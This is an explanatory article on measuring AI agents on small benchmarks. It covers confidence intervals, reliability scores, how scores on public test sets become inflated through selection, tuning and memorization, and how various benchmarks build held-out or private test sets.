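Accuracy on a small benchmark is a rough estimate. If an agent solves 36 of 45 tasks, its accuracy is 80%, but it might have scored higher or lower on another 45 tasks of the same kind. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for its underlying accuracy. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for success rates:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

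half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 45, the centre is 0.776 and the half-width is 0.115, so the interval runs from about 66% to 89%. The centre is a little below 80% because the formula pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which makes it useful for very good agents. For a perfect score of 45 out of 45, the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 92% to 100%.

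Intervals this wide make neighbouring ranks unreliable. In Kapoor and colleagues' results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, four agents tie for first place with 27 of 50 tasks, or 54%. The Wilson interval for that score runs from 40% to 67%, which includes the scores of the next eight agents, the lowest of which is 42%. The 12 agents' costs range from $163 to $1,790. Their accuracy ranking is therefore weak evidence of which agents are better, but some of the cost differences are large enough to matter to a buyer.

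Overlapping intervals don't prove that two agents are equally good. When both agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them more precisely by counting only the tasks that one solved and the other failed. If each agent runs once, the lead must still be at least six tasks to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and six is enough only if the weaker agent solved nothing that the stronger one missed. On a 45-task benchmark, six tasks are 13 percentage points.

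Running each task several times helps, but five runs of 45 tasks give less information than 225 separate tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. An uncertainty interval that treated the attempts as independent would be too narrow. Kapoor and colleagues ran each HumanEval agent five times and calculated intervals from the five overall scores instead. Those intervals show how much an agent's score would vary if it were run on the same problems again, but not how well it would do on new ones.

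Confidence intervals don't account for changes in the test setup. HAL's paper reports 30.9% for low-effort o4-mini on the 307 problems of USACO, but in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues listed the same model and scaffold at 53.1% on HAL's website. Chance can't plausibly explain a 22-point gap on so many problems, so something in the setup, such as the scaffold's code or the hosted model, probably changed between the two runs.

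### Measuring reliability

Retrying works on HumanEval because the example tests catch most failures. An agent serving an airline's customer usually gets one attempt, with no test to catch a mistake. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at a task. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99%, but the chance that all five succeed is 8%. Researchers call the first figure pass@5 and the second pass^5.

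Rabanser and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in February 2026, aimed to measure such differences separately from accuracy. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers ask how a system fails as well as how often. The final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team tested them on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks, after removing 24 airline tasks that other researchers had found to contain errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

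**Consistency** is how similarly an agent behaves each time it runs. For outcomes, the score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while one that solves every task in three of five runs scores 0.04. The overall consistency score also includes whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and how much its use of resources varies.

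**Robustness** is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. An agent whose accuracy falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9. To measure this, the team made some tool calls fail, altered the names and formats of the data, and reworded the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

**Calibration** is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. If an agent reports about 90% confidence on ten tasks and solves six of them, the gap for that group is 0.3. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap across all groups, weighted by group size.

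**Discrimination** is an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures. The score is the share of all pairs of one solved and one failed task in which the agent was more confident about the solved one, so guessing gives about 0.5. An agent that solves 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check.

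Princeton University publishes the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |

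### What the reliability scores show

Discrimination was the weakest area. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, had the lowest discrimination score, 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying which tasks it had solved. Recent models, especially Claude models, are better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. But Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination improved only somewhat on τ-bench and not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

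High consistency is useful only when an agent is also accurate. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 with 71.1% accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

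The scores depend heavily on the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. A company that tested the agent only on the first kind of task could find it less consistent than expected on the second.

The outcome consistency scores are also somewhat too high. With only five runs, an agent whose result on every task was a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, because four or all five runs of some tasks would match by luck. An earlier formula, which the team has since corrected, made scores too low by giving zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same result. *New Paper*, a summary of the first version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, therefore gave a much lower range of 30% to 75%.

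Most agents coped well with tool failures, and 12 of the 15 scored at least 0.95. However, the test may have been too easy. The team's software interferes with 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive tries, so only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where a small misreading can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

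### Is reliability falling behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues average an agent's scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability covers both calibration and discrimination. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action. Their main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

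Between the least and most reliable agents in Princeton University's table, accuracy rises by 58 percentage points, from 16.7% to 74.6%, while reliability rises by only 0.18, from 0.69 to 0.87. The gap between these gains looks much smaller relative to the room for improvement, because reliability started closer to its maximum. Accuracy closed 70% of the distance to a perfect score, and reliability closed 58%.

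The reliability score also partly depends on accuracy. For predictability it uses the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent with 50% accuracy that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.75. An agent with 80% accuracy that always reported 80% confidence would score 0.84, although it would be no better at spotting its mistakes. The most accurate agent in the study scored 0.81, slightly worse than if it had reported its average success rate every time.

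Rabanser and colleagues accept in principle the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent would not need a separate reliability score, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But they estimate that an agent acting alone in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

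They also acknowledge that reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their first version continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They can't test this with their data, since none of the 15 agents has reached 90%. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold might make the same models more or less reliable.

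## Why scores on a public test set overstate ability

A confidence interval allows for luck in one agent's score, but it is valid only if nobody built or chose the agent with those tasks in mind. Developers often do both on a public test set, so their agents' scores can be too high by more than the interval suggests.

### Three routes to an inflated score

A score on a public test set can overstate an agent's ability if, for example, the model saw the answers in training or the developer built the agent around known tasks.

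If a developer tries many versions of an agent on the same test and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. Scores can therefore be too high even without leaked answers or special instructions.

New tasks of the same kind will expose memorized answers and agent versions that scored well by luck. They may not expose an agent built around that kind of task, because its special instructions can work on the new tasks too. Detecting such an agent requires tasks of a different kind.

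### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of an agent, each with a true accuracy of 50% on tasks of a certain kind, and tests them all on the same 45 tasks. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or 7.5 percentage points. If the versions succeed and fail independently of each other, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The highest-scoring version would therefore score about 64% on average, although it would solve only 50% of new tasks.

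The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as the test gets larger:

| Versions tried | Expected best score, 45 tasks | 500 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| 20 | 64% | 54% | 51% |
| 100 | 69% | 56% | 51% |

With 20 versions and 500 tasks, the inflation is about 4 points. In practice some versions are better than others, so the top version usually scores highest because of both ability and luck. It makes sense to pick that version, but its score on the test used to select it tends to overstate its accuracy.

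Versions of one agent also tend to fail on the same tasks, which reduces the inflation. If ρ is the correlation between two versions' results on the same task, the inflation is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ), so it disappears when all the versions solve exactly the same tasks. If the versions have 50% accuracy and any two get the same result on seven tasks out of eight, ρ is 0.75 and the inflation is halved. The best of 20 such versions on 45 tasks should then score about 57%.

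Shared errors seem to be common. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) split the test data of a photo-rating competition 20 different ways and found that the scores of the top 50 entries mostly rose and fell together.

### Why it matters when a developer chooses the versions

If a developer settles on all the versions before testing any of them, a standard bound limits the damage:

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

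Here k is the number of versions, n is the number of tasks and ε is the size of the error. With 20 versions and 500 tasks, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within about 8 points of the true accuracy. With 2,000 versions, the margin grows only to about 11 points, because it depends on the logarithm of k. With 20 versions and 45 tasks, the margin is 27 points.

The bound adds up the risk of a misleading score for each version on a list fixed in advance. Developers rarely have such a list, because they look at the scores, keep the changes that raised them and build the next version on those changes. If the test had contained other tasks, they would have seen other scores and built other versions. For the bound to apply, the list would have to include every version they might have built after every possible series of scores, and it could grow exponentially with the number of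 steps.

Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that inflates scores on a test of yes-or-no questions. A participant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The vote combines their small advantages over chance. On a 45-question test, 100 random submissions would be enough for a final score of about 80%, while the best single submission would score about 69%. The participant would still get only about half of any new questions right.

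Few agent tasks have yes-or-no answers, so the attack would rarely work on an agent benchmark. But a developer who keeps every prompt change that solves one more task does something similar without meaning to cheat.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows in a simulation how reusing a holdout set can inflate scores. The simulation used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy on new data. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. One remedy is to limit what developers learn from each test.

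Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set:

1. The organizer chooses a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for how many times the algorithm may reveal a holdout score.
2. When the analyst submits a model, the algorithm measures its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two figures differ by less than the threshold, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the holdout result is similar.
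4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy with a small random error added, and the budget falls by one.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also varies the threshold at random, which makes it harder for the analyst to work out the exact holdout score by submitting slightly different models. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second simulation, where 20 of the measurements did carry information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

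An analyst can submit a very large number of models this way, as long as few of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted models the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout set's size.

An agent benchmark could in principle use its public tasks as the training set and private tasks as the holdout, but the mathematical guarantee needs far more data than any agent benchmark has. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires more than a million holdout examples for 20 submissions, a budget of one, and answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. They did not intend those settings for practical use. Their simulation worked with looser ones but still used 10,000 holdout examples.

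### The Ladder leaderboard

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which each team wants to know its best score so far. The leaderboard compares each new submission's score with the team's previous best. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and a team's best score is 50%. If the next submission scores 53%, the leaderboard still shows 50%, so the team can't tell whether its change helped slightly or did harm. If a later submission scores 57%, the leaderboard shows 55%. The displayed score can therefore improve at most about 20 times, however many submissions the team makes. The bound for fixed versions failed because there were too many possible score histories, and this limit greatly reduces their number.

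In a practical version, the leaderboard calculates the margin from how much the new and old submissions differ across the test examples, so the organizer doesn't have to choose one.

On an ordinary leaderboard, an attack can make the error grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of examples. With the Ladder, the error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. Blum and Hardt simulated the random-answer attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from the photo-rating competition, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but there was little overfitting for it to prevent in this one.

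The Ladder is less useful for small test sets. With k = 20 submissions and n = 45 tasks, the cube root of log(k)/n is 0.4, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets participants overfit the Ladder severely when the sample is small. A participant can also get more feedback by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

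Blum and Hardt suggest that many people already follow something like the Ladder without knowing it. If researchers use a test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one, they may overfit much less than the theory allows.

### What new test data showed

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same test images from two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets from the same sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

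The pattern across models suggests that overfitting did not cause the drops. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, the ranking stayed almost the same and the better models usually lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

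Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set that differed in how readily human annotators had recognized the images. All the images had correct labels, but average accuracy varied by about 14 points between versions. The experiment doesn't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, avoids the problem of harder new examples because it usually splits a test set at random into two parts. A public leaderboard shows scores on one part during the competition, and a private leaderboard based on the other decides the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting, even in a competition with about 35,000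 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was within 2 points in either direction. Some of the highest-ranked submissions seemed to overfit, but typically by less than one point.

Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organizers had not split the data randomly. The other four had very little test data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 100 and 209, and a set of recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as special cases, because small test sets also make scores noisy. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

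More recently, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably.

Individual teams can still overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition about the Higgs boson with almost 2,000 participants. The team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. It had said it adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on past Kaggle competitions and compares their scores with the private leaderboards, because human entrants sometimes overfit the public ones.

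### GSM1k and memorized answers

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies are about tuning and selection, but researchers testing language models also have to consider memorized answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) studied GSM8k, a popular public set of school maths problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from language models, and kept this new set, GSM1k, private.

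To avoid the ImageNet problem, the researchers checked that the new problems were about as hard as those in GSM8k. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets.

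Some other models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems than on GSM8k's, including almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k's problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorized the problems. This relationship explained only about a third of the variation in the drop (Spearman's r² = 0.36), so memorization was probably not the only cause.

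The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them than that developers removed test problems from the training data more carefully. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Models that had overfitted could still reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems.

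### Why small agent benchmarks may be more exposed

This evidence is only partly reassuring for agents. Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, and the largest Kaggle competitions had more test examples than that. Many agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks or fewer, so they are closer in size to the small competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside.

Agent developers also see much more than Kaggle participants do. During a competition, participants have the test inputs and a score but not the correct answers. With a public agent benchmark, developers can read each task, study the logs of failed attempts and often read the scoring code.

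Agent developers also have more freedom than image-classification researchers to adapt to the test tasks they see. Recht and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may have resisted overfitting because researchers trained them in similar ways on the same data, which limited adaptation to particular test images. An agent developer can add any instruction to a scaffold, including one that helps with only a single task.

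Running an agent can cost hundreds of dollars, so developers may try fewer versions than Kaggle participants. Those versions often use the same model, so they make many of the same errors. Both factors mainly reduce the inflation that comes from picking the best-scoring version. They do little to stop a developer from reading the test tasks and tailoring the agent's instructions to them, which may take only one attempt.

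### What a benchmark should hold out

A held-out test set protects against this only if it differs from the public tasks in the right way. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the ones its developers have seen. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable held-out set or plans for one:

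| Level | What the agent should be able to do | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under stable conditions, such as solving US school maths problems | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after the website's layout changes | Examples unlike the public ones | 3 of 6 |
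| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as using the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | Tasks in different domains, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks met the standard. Seven had no held-out set and no stated plans for one, though two of these, MINT and τ-bench, had plans for new tasks.

Other benchmarks had held-out sets that were too similar to their public tasks. ALFWorld, a test of household chores in a simulated home, holds back some rooms, but the chores in them are of the same six types as the public ones. An agent with separate instructions for each type could do well on the held-out set and still fail at a seventh type of chore. Mind2Web was the only domain-general benchmark to meet the standard, because it held back two entire categories of websites.

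These counts date from July 2024 and depend partly on judgement. Many benchmark designers had not said how general an agent they wanted to test, so Kapoor and colleagues had to infer it from the papers.

### The STeP agent on WebArena

SteP, the leading agent on WebArena in 2024, shows what can happen without a suitable held-out set. Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) gave the agent a library of 14 "policies", prompts with instructions and examples for particular jobs, such as searching a list of orders. Any policy can call another policy or itself. For example, to find everything a user has changed across several software projects, a policy for searching lists goes through the projects and calls itself to search each one.

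The developers designed the library by grouping WebArena's own task types by function. The 14 policies cover at least 50 of the benchmark's 170 task types, and the order-search policy alone covers 30 tasks. In the paper, STeP solved 33.5% of the tasks, while the best earlier agent solved 14.9%. The gains were largest on the shopping site and the copy of Reddit, where the policies covered a larger share of the task types.

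Sodhi and colleagues also tested an agent with a single 8,000-token prompt containing as many of the same instructions and examples as would fit. It solved 23% of the tasks. Instructions written for WebArena's tasks therefore seem to account for about 8 points of STeP's gain over the earlier agent. Most of the remaining 10 points probably come from splitting the instructions into policies that can call each other, though the single prompt also left out some instructions.

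Kapoor and colleagues object that some policies depend on details of WebArena's websites. To open a Reddit user's profile, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This would stop working if the site changed its address format. Even small risks like this add up over a long task. If each policy call had a 99% chance of working, 30 calls in a row would all work only 74% of the time.

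Sodhi and colleagues developed STeP with a different goal from that of WebArena's designers, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Its purpose was to show that an agent can combine reusable policies to carry out tasks known in advance, so it made sense to write policies for those tasks. Sodhi and colleagues also list the handwritten policies as a limitation, because anyone using STeP on a new kind of website would have to identify the common tasks and write new prompts.

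The leaderboard score can still mislead a company looking for an agent that works on unfamiliar websites. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do far worse on such sites, but WebArena has no held-out websites to test this on.

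## How held-out test sets are built and what they reveal

Benchmark designers have to withhold part of the benchmark to find out whether an agent like STeP works beyond the tasks its developers have read. They can hide the answers, the tasks or just the numbers in the tasks. They can also keep writing new tasks, so that a model's training data can't include them.

| Design | What developers can see | What they can't see |
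|---|---|---|
| Public questions, hidden answers | All the questions | The answers |
| Hidden tasks | A few sample tasks | The test tasks |
| Private seed | Sample tasks and the program that makes new ones | The numbers in the new tasks |
| Recent tasks | Everything, once the tasks are out | Nothing, but older models trained before the tasks existed |
| Frozen set | Everything | Nothing, until the owner swaps in new tasks |

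### Public questions with hidden answers

GAIA, a test of web search and reasoning, has 466 questions. Its designers published all of them but withheld the answers to 300 for an official leaderboard. Developers run their own agents on those 300 questions and upload the agents' answers for scoring.

This keeps the official answers out of training data and off the web. Developers can still read the questions, work out some answers by hand and write instructions for their agents to fit them. Every upload also returns a score, and a developer who uploads often enough can learn from the scores. Blum and Hardt's Ladder addresses this problem. Because developers run the agents themselves, the leaderboard's owners can't be sure how an agent reached its answers.

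Hidden answers work best when an answer is a number, a name or a short list. For a coding task, the owner has to run hidden tests on the agent's program.

### Why encryption is weaker than holding out

Siegel and colleagues divided CORE-Bench's 90 papers into 45 for developing agents and 45 for testing them, and encrypted the test set. The password is in the benchmark's public code repository, since anyone who wants to run the test needs it.

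Encryption keeps the tasks out of training data that companies collect automatically from the web, because a scraper picks up only scrambled text. But unlike a real held-out set, the encrypted file has a public password, so a developer can still decrypt it, read the tasks and tune an agent to them. If anyone posts a decrypted copy, scrapers can collect that too.

HAL's results for CORE-Bench Hard come from these same 45 papers. Kapoor and colleagues ran every agent in a shared harness, which prevents improvised scoring and unequal time limits, but the agents' developers could have studied the test beforehand and tuned their agents to it. A held-out set would prevent that. GAIA's official leaderboard keeps its answers hidden but doesn't require agents to be run under common conditions.

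HAL's experience with TAU-bench shows that a harness can run an agent without any problem even when the agent's scaffold contains test tasks. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository. The team found the leak in the logs only after paying for the runs, and then discarded the scaffold.

### Fresh cases from a private seed

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests agents on 41 kinds of electrical engineering task, such as setting the relays that cut off a faulty power line or scheduling generators at the lowest cost. A program checks each answer by recalculating the physics.

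The benchmark has no stored held-out cases. A generator makes them from a seed, a number that determines all of a program's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same cases. The process has four steps:

1. The generator takes a public case and uses the private seed to draw new numbers for it, such as the demand for power at each hour.
2. A reference solver, a program written for that kind of task, solves the new case.
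3. The scoring program checks that the solution respects every physical limit and that no small change to it would score higher.
4. If the case fails a check, the generator draws new numbers.

Anyone can read the generator and judge whether its cases are fair, but only the person with the seed knows the actual cases. The operator publishes overall scores but keeps the agents' answers and logs private because they would reveal the cases. Once the operator discloses a round's cases, the next round needs a new seed, which takes almost no effort to create.

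To test the generator, Trashchenkov drew eight cases of each kind. The reference solvers handled all 328 cases. For 40 of the 41 kinds, all eight cases were different. The remaining kind, in which the agent has to find the faulty section of a network, gave only four different cases because a small network has few places for a fault.

In June 2026 three agents each attempted one public and one held-out case of every kind:

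| Agent | Public score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.951 | 0.973 |

All three agents did slightly better on the held-out cases than on the public ones. If they had memorized public answers, they should have done worse. The differences amount to about one task out of 41, so this test could have detected only a large effect. The benchmark was also new, which left little time for its public cases to enter training data. Trashchenkov therefore presents the generator as protection for later, when models may have trained on the public cases.

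New numbers do not protect against an agent built for these 41 kinds of task. The reference solvers are public, so a developer could copy them into a scaffold and score close to 1.0 with any seed.

### Tasks newer than the model

Public tasks become less useful as tests as models train on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark, which the company published in August 2024, as increasingly contaminated.

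SWE-rebench, a leaderboard from the company Nebius, deals with contamination by continually collecting new problems from open-source software projects. It marks a result as possibly contaminated if the problem is older than the model's release. The tasks are public, but a model released before a problem arose can't have trained on its solution.

Each new model may have been trained on the problems already collected, so the test's owner has to keep collecting new ones and running agents on them. This month's problems may also be harder than last month's, so scores from different months are comparable only if the owner retests the older agents on the new problems. Using recent problems also doesn't reveal whether developers built an agent specifically for fixing problems in open-source Python projects.

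### Frozen sets that the owner later rotates

*ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) uses "holdout" more loosely, to mean a frozen set of tasks that anyone can read, along with the programs that score them. The benchmark tests agents that run in software such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Its holdout has 68 tasks, and its full set, which may change over time, has 102.

Freezing the test means that agents tested months apart face identical tasks, but it doesn't prevent tuning. Xiao acknowledges that publishing the tasks makes overfitting more likely and recommends rotating them or delaying their release. Under this proposal, the owner would also publish a hash of each task, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. Once the task is public, outsiders could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. Developers would declare whether they had tuned their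 agents on the benchmark.

Rotation also lets the owner publish retired tasks for others to check. But as with SWE-rebench, the new tasks may differ in difficulty from the old ones.

ClawProBench's results can't show whether developers have overfitted the full set. Across 29 models, the correlation between full-set and frozen-set ranks was 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.54, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. The sets also differ in content, since the frozen tasks all involve working with files, while the full set includes browser, messaging and scheduled-job tasks. When choosing the frozen tasks, Xiao also favored ones that separated six trial models, so the frozen set is not a random sample of office work.

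### ARC-AGI-3's hidden games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, goes further and hides tasks that differ in kind from its public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of original puzzle games. Each game has several levels and appears on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys or select a cell, and the game changes only when the agent acts. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

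The foundation made 135 games for three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing models that run on their providers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | Judging entries to the foundation's prize competition |

The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The foundation chose this design after its experience with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two earlier benchmarks of grid puzzles. Their private puzzles were similar to the public ones, so a developer could have a model generate puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. This would prepare the model well for the private puzzles even if none had leaked.

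The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the same colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised the model's score.

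Scores in ARC-AGI-3 depend on how few actions an agent needs. For each level that the agent completes, the score is

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first try. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The test stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

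When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. Those models are now several releases old. The scoring formula also makes such scores lower than a simple count of levels would. For example, an agent that completed only the first level of every game, in four times as many actions as a person, would score 0.4%. The claim that humans can solve every game rests on tests in which ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it.

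### Who can appear on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard

The official leaderboard is meant to show how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for, so its rules exclude two kinds of preparation.

The foundation never lists scores on the public games, because it can't tell whether a developer has used them and because they are easier than the private ones. To show how little a public score means, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying the moves of human players.

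The foundation also bans custom scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. It gives every model the same short prompt, telling it that it is playing a game, its goal is to win and it should reply with an action. The foundation provides no tools, although a company could run some on its own servers without the foundation knowing. The foundation also can't rule out that a company has trained its model on similar games.

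An experiment before launch, in which researchers built custom scaffolds around three public games, supports the ban. A team from Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so it didn't have to reread every grid. With this scaffold, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

The foundation then tried the scaffolds on the rest of the public games, which the researchers had not seen. The results differed sharply between games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with the Duke scaffold on a version of one game, TR87, but scored 0.0% with or without it on another, BP35.

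*ARC-AGI-3* takes this as clear evidence that success on games a scaffold's builders have seen does not carry over to new ones. The published details support the weaker conclusion that a scaffold's benefits can be very uneven, and that a good result on a few games is a poor guide to the next one. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked on, so the Duke scaffold helped enormously on at least one new game. The experiment also shows that Claude Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play TR87 well, since both runs used the same model.

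People who use agents nearly always run them in scaffolds, so the ban makes the official score a poor estimate of what the best available agent can do. The foundation has a second leaderboard for custom scaffolds, but developers report their own scores there and the foundation doesn't normally check them. The foundation expects the most general ideas from scaffolds to eventually be built into the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, started as a way of prompting models, and companies later trained models to do it.

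### SWE-bench Pro's public and private scores

SWE-bench Pro has the best-known comparison of public and private agent tasks. The data company Scale AI built it from real changes to software, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | Open-source projects | Everyone | Public leaderboard |
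| Private | 276 | 18 codebases owned by startups | Scale and its partners | Separate public leaderboard |
| Held-out | 858 | Other open-source projects | Scale | Not published |

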